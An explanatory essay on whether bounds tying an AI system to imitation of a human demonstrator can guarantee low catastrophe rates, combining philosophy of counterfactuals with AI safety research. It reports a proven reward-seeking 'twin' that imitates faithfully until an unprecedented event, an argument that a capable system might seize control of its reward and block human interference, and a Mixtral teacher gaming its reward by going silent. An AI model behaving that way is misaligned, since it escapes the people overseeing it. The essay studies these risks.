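Nobody could have demonstrated these proofs to Astra, but a human could still conceivably find them. Bloom chose problems whose solutions would be worth publishing in a leading journal if a person found them, and a mathematician might have solved some of them eventually. The lack of a demonstrator also matters less here than in most jobs, because Lean can check a proof whoever wrote it, while no comparable check exists for a plan to run a country's hospitals.

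These results don't show that imitation alone can get this far. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as well as reinforcement learning and alignment. When Scientific American asked how OpenAI had trained an earlier model for mathematics competitions, a researcher explained reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior and penalizes bad. According to OpenAI, the model that settled the conjecture about distances was a general-purpose reasoning model without special training in mathematics, but it could still have learned a lot from rewards for reasoning well in general. Rewards can teach a system things that no person has shown it, just as a program can play against itself to learn a game that nobody has ever played.

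Selecting among samples can also let a system outperform its demonstrator without further training. Suppose a company samples N proofs from a perfect imitator of a mathematician and keeps one that passes a proof checker. This method has a multiplicative bound with k = N. If the mathematician would write a correct proof only once in a billion attempts, the company needs about a billion samples to have a good chance of finding one. If it used that many samples to pick a plan for a hospital network, and chose the plan with the highest score, the most likely choice could be a plan that would kill thousands of patients, even if the demonstrator would propose it only once in a billion attempts.

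## Whether there is a fact about what a person would do

The administrator destroys databases at some rate in her present job, even if nobody can measure it, but it is less clear that she has a rate for a job she will never hold. "If she ran the country's hospital networks, she would disconnect them during an attack" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen if something false were true. Philosophers disagree about what could make such a claim true.

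### The closest possible world

The standard accounts of counterfactuals use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) argues that "if A were the case, B would be" is true if B is true in the world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. The theory picks exactly one such world for each possible condition A.

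Stalnaker's example is someone who wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. He imagines a world with the same history up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits. He could learn more about that world by asking the secretary what mood the boss was in. This works because only a small change is needed for him to have asked, while putting the administrator in charge of a nation's hospitals would take more than a small change.

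In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis objected that several worlds can be equally close to the actual one. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both could have been French or both Italian, and neither change seems smaller. On Lewis's theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds only if some world with both A and B is closer than every world with A but not B. Because the two possibilities are equally close, it is false that Bizet would have been Italian and also false that he wouldn't have been.

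Stalnaker's original theory can't allow this, because B is either true or false in the one world it picks. It therefore implies *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that either B would be the case or B would not. He later accepted ties but kept the principle. As *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle* explains, he treated the two claims about Bizet as indeterminate and their disjunction as true, since one of them comes out true however the tie is broken. If the worlds in which the administrator disconnects the hospitals are tied with those in which she doesn't, the two philosophers disagree as follows:

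| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker's later view |
|---|---|---|
| She would disconnect them | False | Indeterminate |
| She would not disconnect them | False | Indeterminate |
| Either she would, or she would not | False | True |

Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. People deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that we would be. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that conditional excluded middle has recently become more popular because of this kind of linguistic evidence. But they also point out that the principle suggests there is a fact about how a coin that nobody flips would have landed.

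Neither answer is enough for a safety guarantee. If the administrator either would or would not disconnect the hospitals, but nothing determines which, the company has learned nothing about how likely she is to do it.

### Only chances

Perhaps we can truly say only that she would have, for example, a 10% chance of disconnecting the hospitals. Hájek argues for a general version of this view in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. Suppose a coin has a one-in-a-million chance of landing tails, and nobody tosses it. He thinks it is false that the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, and true only that it would have been extremely likely to.

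Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. If that coin were tossed 100 million times, a rule that treats a high enough chance as sufficient would imply that the first toss would land heads, that the second would too, and so on, so every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10^44, so the same rule implies that at least one toss would land tails. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the contradiction, because the example can use more tosses.

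Suppose the administrator's 5,000 fast copies run 100 million commands a day, and each command has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a database. On average, 100 commands a day would destroy one, so it would be the same mistake to say of each command that it wouldn't.

Hájek concludes that most of the counterfactuals people use are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down", because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that something else would happen. He accepts that such claims are often reasonable to assert. Others try to show that they are true. Leitgeb (2012) gives an account on which a counterfactual can be true despite some exceptions, and contextualists hold that people ignore remote possibilities in ordinary conversation. Hájek replies that the chance existed before anyone mentioned it.

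His standard may be too strict to be useful in everyday conversation, but a company that wants to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster can't use a standard that ignores one-in-a-million possibilities. The company also doesn't need a true claim about which action she would take. A policy consists of probabilities, so it would be enough for each action to have a definite chance in each situation.

### What God could know about her

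Some theologians have held that there are facts about what a person would freely choose, beyond the chance of each choice. In the 1580s, Jesuits and Dominicans began a fierce dispute over how God could control history without taking away free will. The Jesuit Luis de Molina answered that God knows what every possible free person would do in every possible situation, and brings about the situations in which people will freely do what he has planned. Molina called this *middle knowledge*, because it lies between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and his knowledge of what is actual.

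The Jesuits' favorite evidence was a Bible story. David was in the city of Keilah and asked God whether King Saul would come to attack it, and whether its men would hand David over to Saul. God answered yes to both. David left, so neither happened. The Jesuits concluded that God had known what Saul and the men of Keilah would freely have done if David had stayed.

Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asks what could have made it true that Saul would besiege the city if David stayed. The siege itself can't have made it true, because it never happened. If David's staying would have left Saul no alternative but to attack, that would make it true, but then Saul wouldn't have been free in the sense the Jesuits meant. Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would *probably* have attacked, since a free person can change his mind or act out of character.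 Adams notes that this was enough for David to act on, but not enough for Molina, who held that God knows for certain what Saul would have done.

Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, had proposed that each possible person has the property of being someone who would freely do a certain thing in a certain situation, and that nothing further explains it. Adams says he has no idea what such a property would be, though he admits that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it. He is less comfortable with his own example of a butcher who, it seems certain, would have freely sold him a pound of ground beef if he had asked. Adams suggests that there may have been a tiny chance of refusal that people normally ignore, or that the butcher's character would have caused the sale, in which case the butcher would not have been free.

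The main reply to Adams is that he asks for too much. Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, argues that claims about what people would freely choose can be true because they correspond to what would happen, just as claims about future free choices are true because they correspond to what will happen. He doesn't think truths about what will happen are any easier to understand than truths about what would happen. Craig defends middle knowledge by examining the theory that truths need something to make them true, a theory some philosophers think has exceptions.

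The comparison with the future isn't fully convincing, because we can check a prediction that Saul will attack tomorrow by waiting, but we can never observe what he would have done if David had stayed. Otte concedes that he hasn't proved that truths about free choices are possible, only that Adams hasn't proved they aren't. Some recent philosophers accept basic facts about what would happen without appealing to God. Hájek traces this view back to Molina's followers and rejects it in *Contra counterfactism*.

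If Molina was right, the administrator's true probability of taking each action in a fully described emergency is either zero or one. The human catastrophe rate r for that emergency is then also zero or one, so a multiplicative bound on the system either rules out a catastrophe or guarantees nothing, and the company has no way to find out which.

### Where a person's dispositions run out

The administrator's *dispositions* would be a less mysterious basis for a policy. These are the ways she is set up to respond to situations, whether or not they occur, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke used arithmetic to raise a problem for this idea.

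Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit both addition and quus. The skeptic asks what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant. The obvious reply is that she was already disposed to answer 125.

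Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. She has no disposition to give their sum, so her dispositions fit both addition and an operation that differs from it only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, but we don't say they meant an operation that includes those mistakes.

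A policy defined for every finite history has the same problem. A copy that types 20,000 commands a day types 73 million in ten years, which would take the administrator about 1,660 years at her normal pace. The copy is supposed to type the command she would type after that history, but she would have died well over a thousand years before reaching the end of it.

The usual reply is to idealize, so that "what she would answer" means what she would answer with enough time, memory and attention. Kripke says nobody knows what a person with a hugely expanded brain would do, and she might go mad. Someone could add that the expanded brain must still follow the rule she had in mind, but then the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain.

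Other philosophers think he gives up too quickly. Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), argued that a finite thing can have infinitely many dispositions. A fragile glass, for example, would break even in places it could never reach. Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), pointed out that scientists often use idealizations, such as gases whose molecules take up no space, without knowing everything that would be true if such things existed.

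Both replies work best when a theory identifies what can be ignored. We know why glass breaks, so we know that its location makes no difference, but nobody has a theory of how administrators behave in their thousandth year of work. With addition, we can at least tell when an idealization has gone wrong by checking it against the correct answer, but no such answer exists for how the administrator would run the hospitals.

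### Ideal advisors

Moral philosophers have a similar difficulty with the idea that what is good for someone is what she would want for herself if fully informed. To compare two lives properly, she might need to know what it is like to live each one.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers two ways of giving a person firsthand knowledge of the lives she could lead. The first way is for her to live them one after another and remember them all. But some lives depend on ignorance. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what other options society offers, and nobody can experience that life as it really is while remembering the alternatives. The second way is for her to forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly received so many conflicting memories would judge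 reliably.

Connie Rosati stressed in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that experiences change the person who has them. What someone wants after two experiences may depend on their order, and the fully informed version of a person may be so different from the original that it isn't clear why the informed version's opinion should count.

Suppose the company prepares the administrator to run the hospital networks by having her spend a year on intensive care wards and a year with a team that investigates cyberattacks. If she starts on the wards, and a patient dies while the computers are down, she may spend the second year looking for ways to fight an attack without disconnecting anything. If she starts with the investigators, she may arrive on the wards convinced that hospitals should disconnect as soon as they are attacked, and put her effort into teaching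 nurses to work on paper. If the same two experiences lead to different decisions depending on their order, the phrase "what she would do if she were properly prepared" doesn't refer to either decision until someone chooses the order.

### Whether character carries over

Idealization would matter less if people's characters were stable across situations. An honest and careful administrator would then probably remain honest and careful when put in charge of the hospitals.

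*Situationists* doubt this. Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), argued that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), allowed that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in one type of situation, but not broad ones. Besides Milgram's work, situationists often cite *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson. Seminary students walked past a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those who weren't in a hurry, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late.

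*Studies in Deceit* (Hartshorne and May, 1928) gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. Children's honesty on one kind of test correlated at only about 0.2 with their honesty on another.

Critics object that the experimenters decided what counted as the same trait. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about Errors* (2002), noted that a child who pockets stray coins but never cheats on a test isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the child may not think of taking the coins as stealing. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argued that character in the traditional sense is about how people reason and what they care about, which a single act may not reveal.

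Another reply is that weak correlations between single acts are compatible with strong correlations between averages. If any two acts correlate at 0.2, a person's average over 25 acts correlates at about 0.86 with her average over another 25. That would reassure an employer who cares about ordinary performance, but a catastrophe may depend on one decision. On the same assumptions, even an unlimited record of someone's past behavior correlates at most at √0.2, or about 0.45, with what she does on one new occasion, and so accounts for at most a fifth of the variation between people on that occasion. This assumes that the new occasion is like the old ones.

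In a study published in 1994, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a summer camp and found a different kind of stability. One child might reliably become aggressive when other children teased him but not when an adult warned him, and another might do the reverse. A list of such patterns is very close to a policy, because it gives a response to each kind of situation. A long record can reveal these patterns, but only for situations that appear in it.

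### A brain with definite chances

A physicalist could say that the question is easier than all of this suggests. The administrator's brain is a physical object, so if it were in the situation, the laws of physics would fix the chance of each action, whether or not anyone could calculate it. If the laws are deterministic, each chance is zero or one.

This is probably right about a completely specified brain in completely specified surroundings. But "the administrator is in charge of the hospitals" specifies neither. Hájek uses this kind of gap to argue that most counterfactuals would be false even in a deterministic world. He imagines a glass that breaks if struck anywhere except on one tough spot. It is false that the glass would break if struck, because "if struck" leaves open whether the blow lands on that spot. Similarly, *unspecific antecedents* points out that "if Bob had wine, his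 medication would cause a severe reaction" seems to imply that it would cause one if he had red wine. A claim that the administrator would have a 10% chance of disconnecting the hospitals therefore seems to imply that she would have that chance both when rested and when exhausted.

Suppose the catastrophe is that she wipes the hospitals' backups, and that physics determines the probability that she does this in each of three states she could be in. The figures are invented.

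| Her state when the attack begins | Chance that she wipes the backups |
|---|---|
| Rested, after years of training for the post | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, but awake for 30 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rested, but tricked into thinking the backups are infected | 1 in 10 |

If the three states have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, her overall rate is about 1 in 900. If the probabilities are 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%, it is about 1 in 8,400. Physics could determine every number in the table without determining the probabilities of the three states. For an ordinary disk failure, those probabilities come from how often she is tired or misinformed when a disk fails, but there are no such frequencies for an emergency she has never faced.

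The theorems widen this gap because a history contains only what was observed and done, not the demonstrator's state of mind. A calm woman and a terrified one could be looking at the same text on a screen.

What the administrator would do also depends on how she reaches the post, which might be through 20 years of promotions, by winning an election, or because everyone senior to her has died in the attack. Each of these could change her, and after two decades of growing power she may have little in common with the woman in the company's logs. The question is also ambiguous, because it could be about her as she is today or as she would be by then.

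One could use actual chances to settle the route to the situation. Hájek (2025) proposes replacing the most similar worlds with conditional chances, which suggests asking how likely she is, as things now stand, to take each action given that the situation arises. This gives an answer for many strange situations, but it may answer the wrong question. If her screen said tomorrow that she now controlled every hospital in the country, she would probably ignore it, as she would the support ticket, and a copy of her that really did control the hospitals would then ignore a real attack. There is no route to a human typing a command within a millisecond, because the chance of that is zero.

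### A set of policies instead of one

A guarantee might not need a single answer about what a person would do. Statisticians sometimes represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of one, an approach Peter Walley developed in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Applying it to a human demonstrator is an inference from the bounds on imitators, and none of the works named here proposes it.

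Let B be the set of *admissible* policies, all those that count as reasonable ways of filling in what the administrator would do. For each policy β in B, there is a probability that it causes the catastrophe C. Let r* be the highest of these probabilities (or, if there is no highest, the smallest number that none of them exceeds). If the system makes C at most k times as likely as some policy in B does, then

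$$P_{\text{system}}(C) \;\le\; k \times r^{*}, \qquad r^{*} = \sup_{\beta \in B} P_{\beta}(C).$$

The company doesn't have to know which policy is the real one, or whether there is one. This resembles Stalnaker's treatment of ties, in which a claim is true if every way of breaking the tie makes it true.

If all three states in the table are admissible, r* is 1 in 10, and a quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of her actions has no guarantee. If only the first is admissible, r* is 1 in 100,000 and the quantilizer's limit is 1 in 10,000. The company can't get the lower figure just by saying it means the administrator at her best, because the same false report could fool an assistant that copies her. To exclude the deceived administrator, the company would have to make sure someone independent checks such reports before they reach the assistant.

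The system must also not switch between policies partway through. Suppose one admissible version of the administrator deletes the main database on Monday and rebuilds it from the backup on Tuesday. Another leaves the database alone on Monday and replaces the backup on Tuesday, deleting the old one first. Both versions always keep at least one copy of the data, but a system that follows the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday destroys both copies. The assumption that stops ratio caps from compounding also prevents this when the catastrophe takes a single command, but it would have to hold for every policy in B.

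A more cautious system could take the lowest probability for each action across B, as the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda does across its top models, but stop for good instead of making a query. In the table, it would wipe the backups with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, even with the deceived administrator in the set. If the world responds to the system as it would to her, each sequence of actions before the stop is at most as likely as it is under every policy in B, so the system's rate up to then is no higher than the lowest rate in the set. However, it may stop very often where the policies differ, and stopping in the middle of an attack could itself kill patients.

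The value of r* then depends on who decides what is admissible. If the set is too narrow, it leaves out ways the administrator could really behave, and if it includes everything she could conceivably do, r* is one. Her logs can narrow the set only for situations she has met. When no human could act at all, as with the command typed in a millisecond, the company has to write the policy itself, for example by telling the assistant to do nothing. The relevant rate is then how often doing nothing leads to catastrophe, not how often the administrator causes one.

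## What imitators do where they have no human example

Even if nothing determines what the administrator would do in charge of a nation's hospitals, an assistant that ends up in that position will do something, and what it does depends partly on how the company trained it. A model trained only to predict her commands gives some probability to every possible command in every situation, even situations unlike any in her logs. Further training on reward makes the commands with the highest reward more likely, including ones she would never type.

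### A twin for every model

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail in new situations even if the demonstrator is perfectly safe. Theorem 1 concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose program A predicts the administrator perfectly. Program A′ makes the same predictions up to her millionth command, and from then on it takes whatever actions earn the most reward. She has typed only 440,000 commands, so both programs fit her logs equally well. The imitator gives A′ less weight only because it is longer. Every other program the imitator considers has a similar variant.

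If the switch takes 40 extra bits to describe, each twin has 2 to the power −40, or about one trillionth, of the original's weight. That ratio can't change before the millionth command, however much data the company collects. Let ξ be the imitator, π* the reward-seeking policy and Δ the number of extra bits. Then for any sequence of actions *a* after the switch,

$$\xi(a) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \log 2.$$

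An imitator acting by itself would hardly ever switch because of these twins. But a system trained for reward can switch with certainty at a KL divergence of about 28 nats from the reference policy, however long it seeks reward afterward. If its limit is 10 nats, it can still switch with a probability of about 39%, as with any event that the reference policy causes once in a trillion times.

A ratio cap would allow the switch far less often, but the company would still need to know how likely the imitator was to do something terrible after the millionth command.

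Forty bits is probably too few for the extra code, which has to describe the event, the reward and a target amount of reward, and include a search procedure. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of this code small but don't give a number. If the extra code totals 1,000 bits, the switch requires 693 nats. If a company allows the copy of the administrator 10 nats a year and lets it save what it doesn't use, the copy would need 69 years to save that many. But if the company allows the same amount per command and the copy works at 100 times her speed, it would need only about eight months. The copy could imitate her faithfully until then and use all 693 nats at once.

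The theorem's limit doesn't depend on the demonstrator's catastrophe rate or directly on the amount of training data. The theorem proves that a low-penalty reward-seeking policy exists, but not that training would find it or that it would do harm. Cohen and colleagues argue separately for the harm, on the grounds that a capable system might secure the highest possible reward by seizing control of whatever sets its reward and stopping people from interfering.

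### How long simple surprises keep coming

More data could help indirectly, because fewer simple events would remain unprecedented. The switch has to be triggered by an event that hasn't happened yet, and a more complicated event takes more bits to describe. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

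Their Proposition 2 shows that this helps extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. The proof uses events of the form "step number T arrives". Most large numbers need a long description, but there is always a larger number with a short one, such as ten to the power of a billion.

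We can't tell from the proposition how soon the next simple event will come. A copy that types 20,000 commands a day reaches its ten-millionth command after 500 days, but its hundred-millionth after almost 14 years. Such round numbers may therefore be rare within a system's working life. But other surprises occur too. Cohen and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

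### The teacher who said nothing

Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral, a language model released in 2023. They used the base version, which its developers had trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and the researchers trained a second policy by reinforcement learning to write the teacher's side. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Base Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

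The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but it stopped restraining the teacher once the teacher found a way to get a lot of reward.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave its empty replies a neutral 0.5, apparently more than the teacher could reliably get by talking. The teacher used most of its allowance on its first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining allowance. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used nearly all of its allowance trying to stay silent but couldn't do so throughout.

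GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the AI teacher was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data, even when it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. They didn't measure the distance from those people, but the theorem predicts that an agent can stay close to a model without staying close to the people the model imitates.

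Doubling the length of the conversation halved the allowance per token, but it didn't make the teacher behave more normally. Silence was about as common as before with a total allowance of 10 nats and more common with 20. A company could therefore report a low KL divergence per command and still have an assistant that behaves nothing like the administrator for most of the year.

The experiment didn't test one step of the argument, the claim that policies earning close to the maximum reward are simple to describe. Going silent is a simple policy, but it would be just as simple if it earned no reward. The teacher could also go silent in an ordinary conversation, so it didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The researchers used only seven training runs and discarded one because the teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward.

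Mixtral is now several generations old. A more capable imitator might predict more accurately that teachers don't behave this way, while more effective reinforcement learning might find stranger behavior that the imitator hasn't ruled out. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports preventing over-optimization in a different way, by training the reward model to give low estimates when it might be wrong. A policy trained on that pessimistic reward did better without a KL limit than with one, whereas a policy trained on the ordinary reward did much worse without the limit. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it doesn't test what happens after an unprecedented event.

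### Staying close to a cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but using the conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the reference policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its top models assigns. The twins then do little damage. If A and A′ are both in the top set and A assigns zero probability to the administrator deleting the backups, the imitator does too, whatever A′ predicts.

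As long as the true model is in the top set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the administrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from her. If a company keeps the assistant within 10 nats of the imitator, the assistant is also within 10 nats of the administrator.

This closes the gap between the person and the model, but KL limits still rule out a catastrophe only if the person's own probability of causing it is zero.

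Nobody knew how to build a usable version of it when the paper came out in 2024. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out an important possibility. They also expect the limit to hold back superhuman performance.

The system must also refuse to act when every command has a probability of zero under at least one of the top models, because any choice would break the KL limit. This is most likely in an unprecedented situation, where the logs contain the least evidence to bring the models into agreement. If the hospitals were attacked, the assistant would then leave the response to a person who has never seen such an attack either.

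### An agent that expects the worst of anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that has no KL limit and applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent seeks reward and can call on a human mentor. It ranks its models of the world by how probable it considers them and keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

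The safety proof uses almost the same trick as Theorem 1, but this time it works in people's favor. The proof adds a twin of the true world that is identical until some event E first happens, after which the twin gives zero reward forever. Before E happens, the agent can't rule out the twin from experience, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among its top models. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

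The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by itself is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior weight. Nobody has to think of E beforehand or write a definition of it. It only has to be an event that a program with limited time and memory could recognize from the history. If the mentor would never cause E either, it will probably never happen.

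Avoiding E this way requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 0.1 and the twin takes 20 extra bits to describe, so its weight is about one in ten million. To keep the chance of causing E below 1%, β must be about 99.9999999%. An agent that prepares for the worst in that many worlds may expect disaster from almost every plan and call the mentor almost every time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of calling the mentor eventually falls to zero and that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, but they give no bound on how long either takes. Their agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of models.

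Unlike an imitator, this agent can come to act very differently from the mentor in ordinary situations. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This is useful if the company wants better repairs than the administrator makes, but it means the guarantee covers only first occurrences. If the administrator has already deleted a live database once, the theorem does not directly protect against the agent deleting another, unless the second deletion is treated as a new event with its own, longer description.

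### Knowing when to ask

Both designs need to call a person at the right time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case this is impossible without constant supervision. Any system that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the system can't ask about most of them and has to guess in those.

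They get a better result from two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy comes from a known family of policies that a system could learn if mistakes weren't catastrophic. The other, which they call local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their system mostly follows its best guess about the mentor's policy, but it asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from every case in which the mentor took the action the system is considering. As the run gets longer, the amount by which the system's total chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

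The guarantee bounds the difference between the system's chance of causing a catastrophe and the mentor's, not the ratio. If the mentor's chance is one in a million and the difference is 1%, the system's chance could be just over 1%. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build such systems if no such mentor exists.

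The bound on the difference also shrinks slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding limit on questions is about 720,000 in the first million steps. A real system might do far better than these worst-case limits, but they are too weak to guarantee a rate of one in a million.

Local generalization fails when two situations look alike but call for opposite actions. Suppose an administrator destroyed a set of backups after a genuine message that they were infected. A forged message may differ from the genuine one by a few characters, and an imitator that responded to it the same way would destroy good backups.

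Software that detects unfamiliar situations can miss such differences too. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the system collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the character ran past it to the right-hand wall. The system had learned to go right, and nothing in its training showed whether the coin or the wall was the goal.

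The researchers then let the system hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random before each level. One of the two best methods was to ask when the system was unsure of its next move. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so the system usually asked when a level had gone on too long. Asking that late works only because running to the wall does no harm. It would not help an assistant that had already deleted the database.

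Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is subtler than the changes these detectors were designed to find. An unprecedented situation could also look ordinary to the administrator's assistant. If the company gives it the password for the backup servers, the alerts on its screen may look the same as before.

A system can also learn about disasters that never happened from how a demonstrator avoids them. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, had a person play a small grid game with a cliff along one edge. The player could give up points to make a move more reliable, and did so near the cliff. From ten games, their method estimated roughly how bad the fall was, while a standard method that ignored care greatly underestimated it after 10,000 games by a computer player. The administrator's logs may contain similar signs, such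 as a pause and a second backup before a risky command, but only for dangers she recognized.

### Language models as forecasters of people

Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is an ambitious attempt to build a general imitator of human choices. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what people chose in 160 psychology experiments, using data on more than 60,000 people and ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the models psychologists had designed for that kind of task.

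The researchers also changed the experiments. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a task that had always had two, and tried logical reasoning problems of a kind that wasn't in the training data. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than Llama alone. This is evidence that an imitator can generalize beyond the exact cases it has seen. But these were all short, low-stakes laboratory tasks, and the researchers could check the predictions against what real people did.

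Critics found that Centaur can behave very unlike a person outside the tests it was designed to pass. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that the model could repeat 256 digits from memory, when people usually manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that didn't depend on understanding the task.

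Its overall score also barely measures how well it predicts rare actions. On average, Centaur's predictions scored as well as if it had given a probability of about 64% to each choice people made, compared with about 57% for the psychologists' models. Suppose people take some terrible action once in a million choices, and a model predicts it once in a thousand. That thousandfold overestimate would worsen the model's average log score by only about 0.001 nats per choice, far too little to offset a lead like Centaur's over the psychologists' models, which was about 0.13.

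In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai (2023) had a language model simulate 100 people in Milgram's obedience experiment, and 75 of them continued to the highest shock. That is far closer to Milgram's 65% than the psychiatrists' forecast was. But the model was almost certainly trained on accounts of the experiment, so it may have reproduced a known result, which the psychiatrists didn't have when they made their forecast.

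In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Yuan Gao and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a less famous game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. People most often ask for 17 or 18, but most of the models asked for 19 or 20. Many of these models had received further training after learning to predict text, so the mismatch doesn't show that a model trained only on prediction would have failed to match people.

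Training that makes a model a better assistant can also make it a worse imitator. When Aher and colleagues had language models simulate people estimating general-knowledge quantities, some of the more heavily trained models gave almost perfect answers where real people had made large mistakes. A company might welcome an assistant that knows more than the administrator it imitates, but the company can't then assume that her record of errors applies to the assistant.

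### Crisis games against human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared OpenAI's models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models simulated teams facing the same choices. The models and the experts broadly agreed on many decisions, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and some of the models' responses were more aggressive.

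The models were especially poor at representing differences between people. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their decisions. When the models wrote out a team's discussion, the players agreed far too readily. A catastrophe rate may depend mostly on unusual people and on whether a colleague objects, so a model that predicts the average team's decisions accurately could still badly misestimate the rate.

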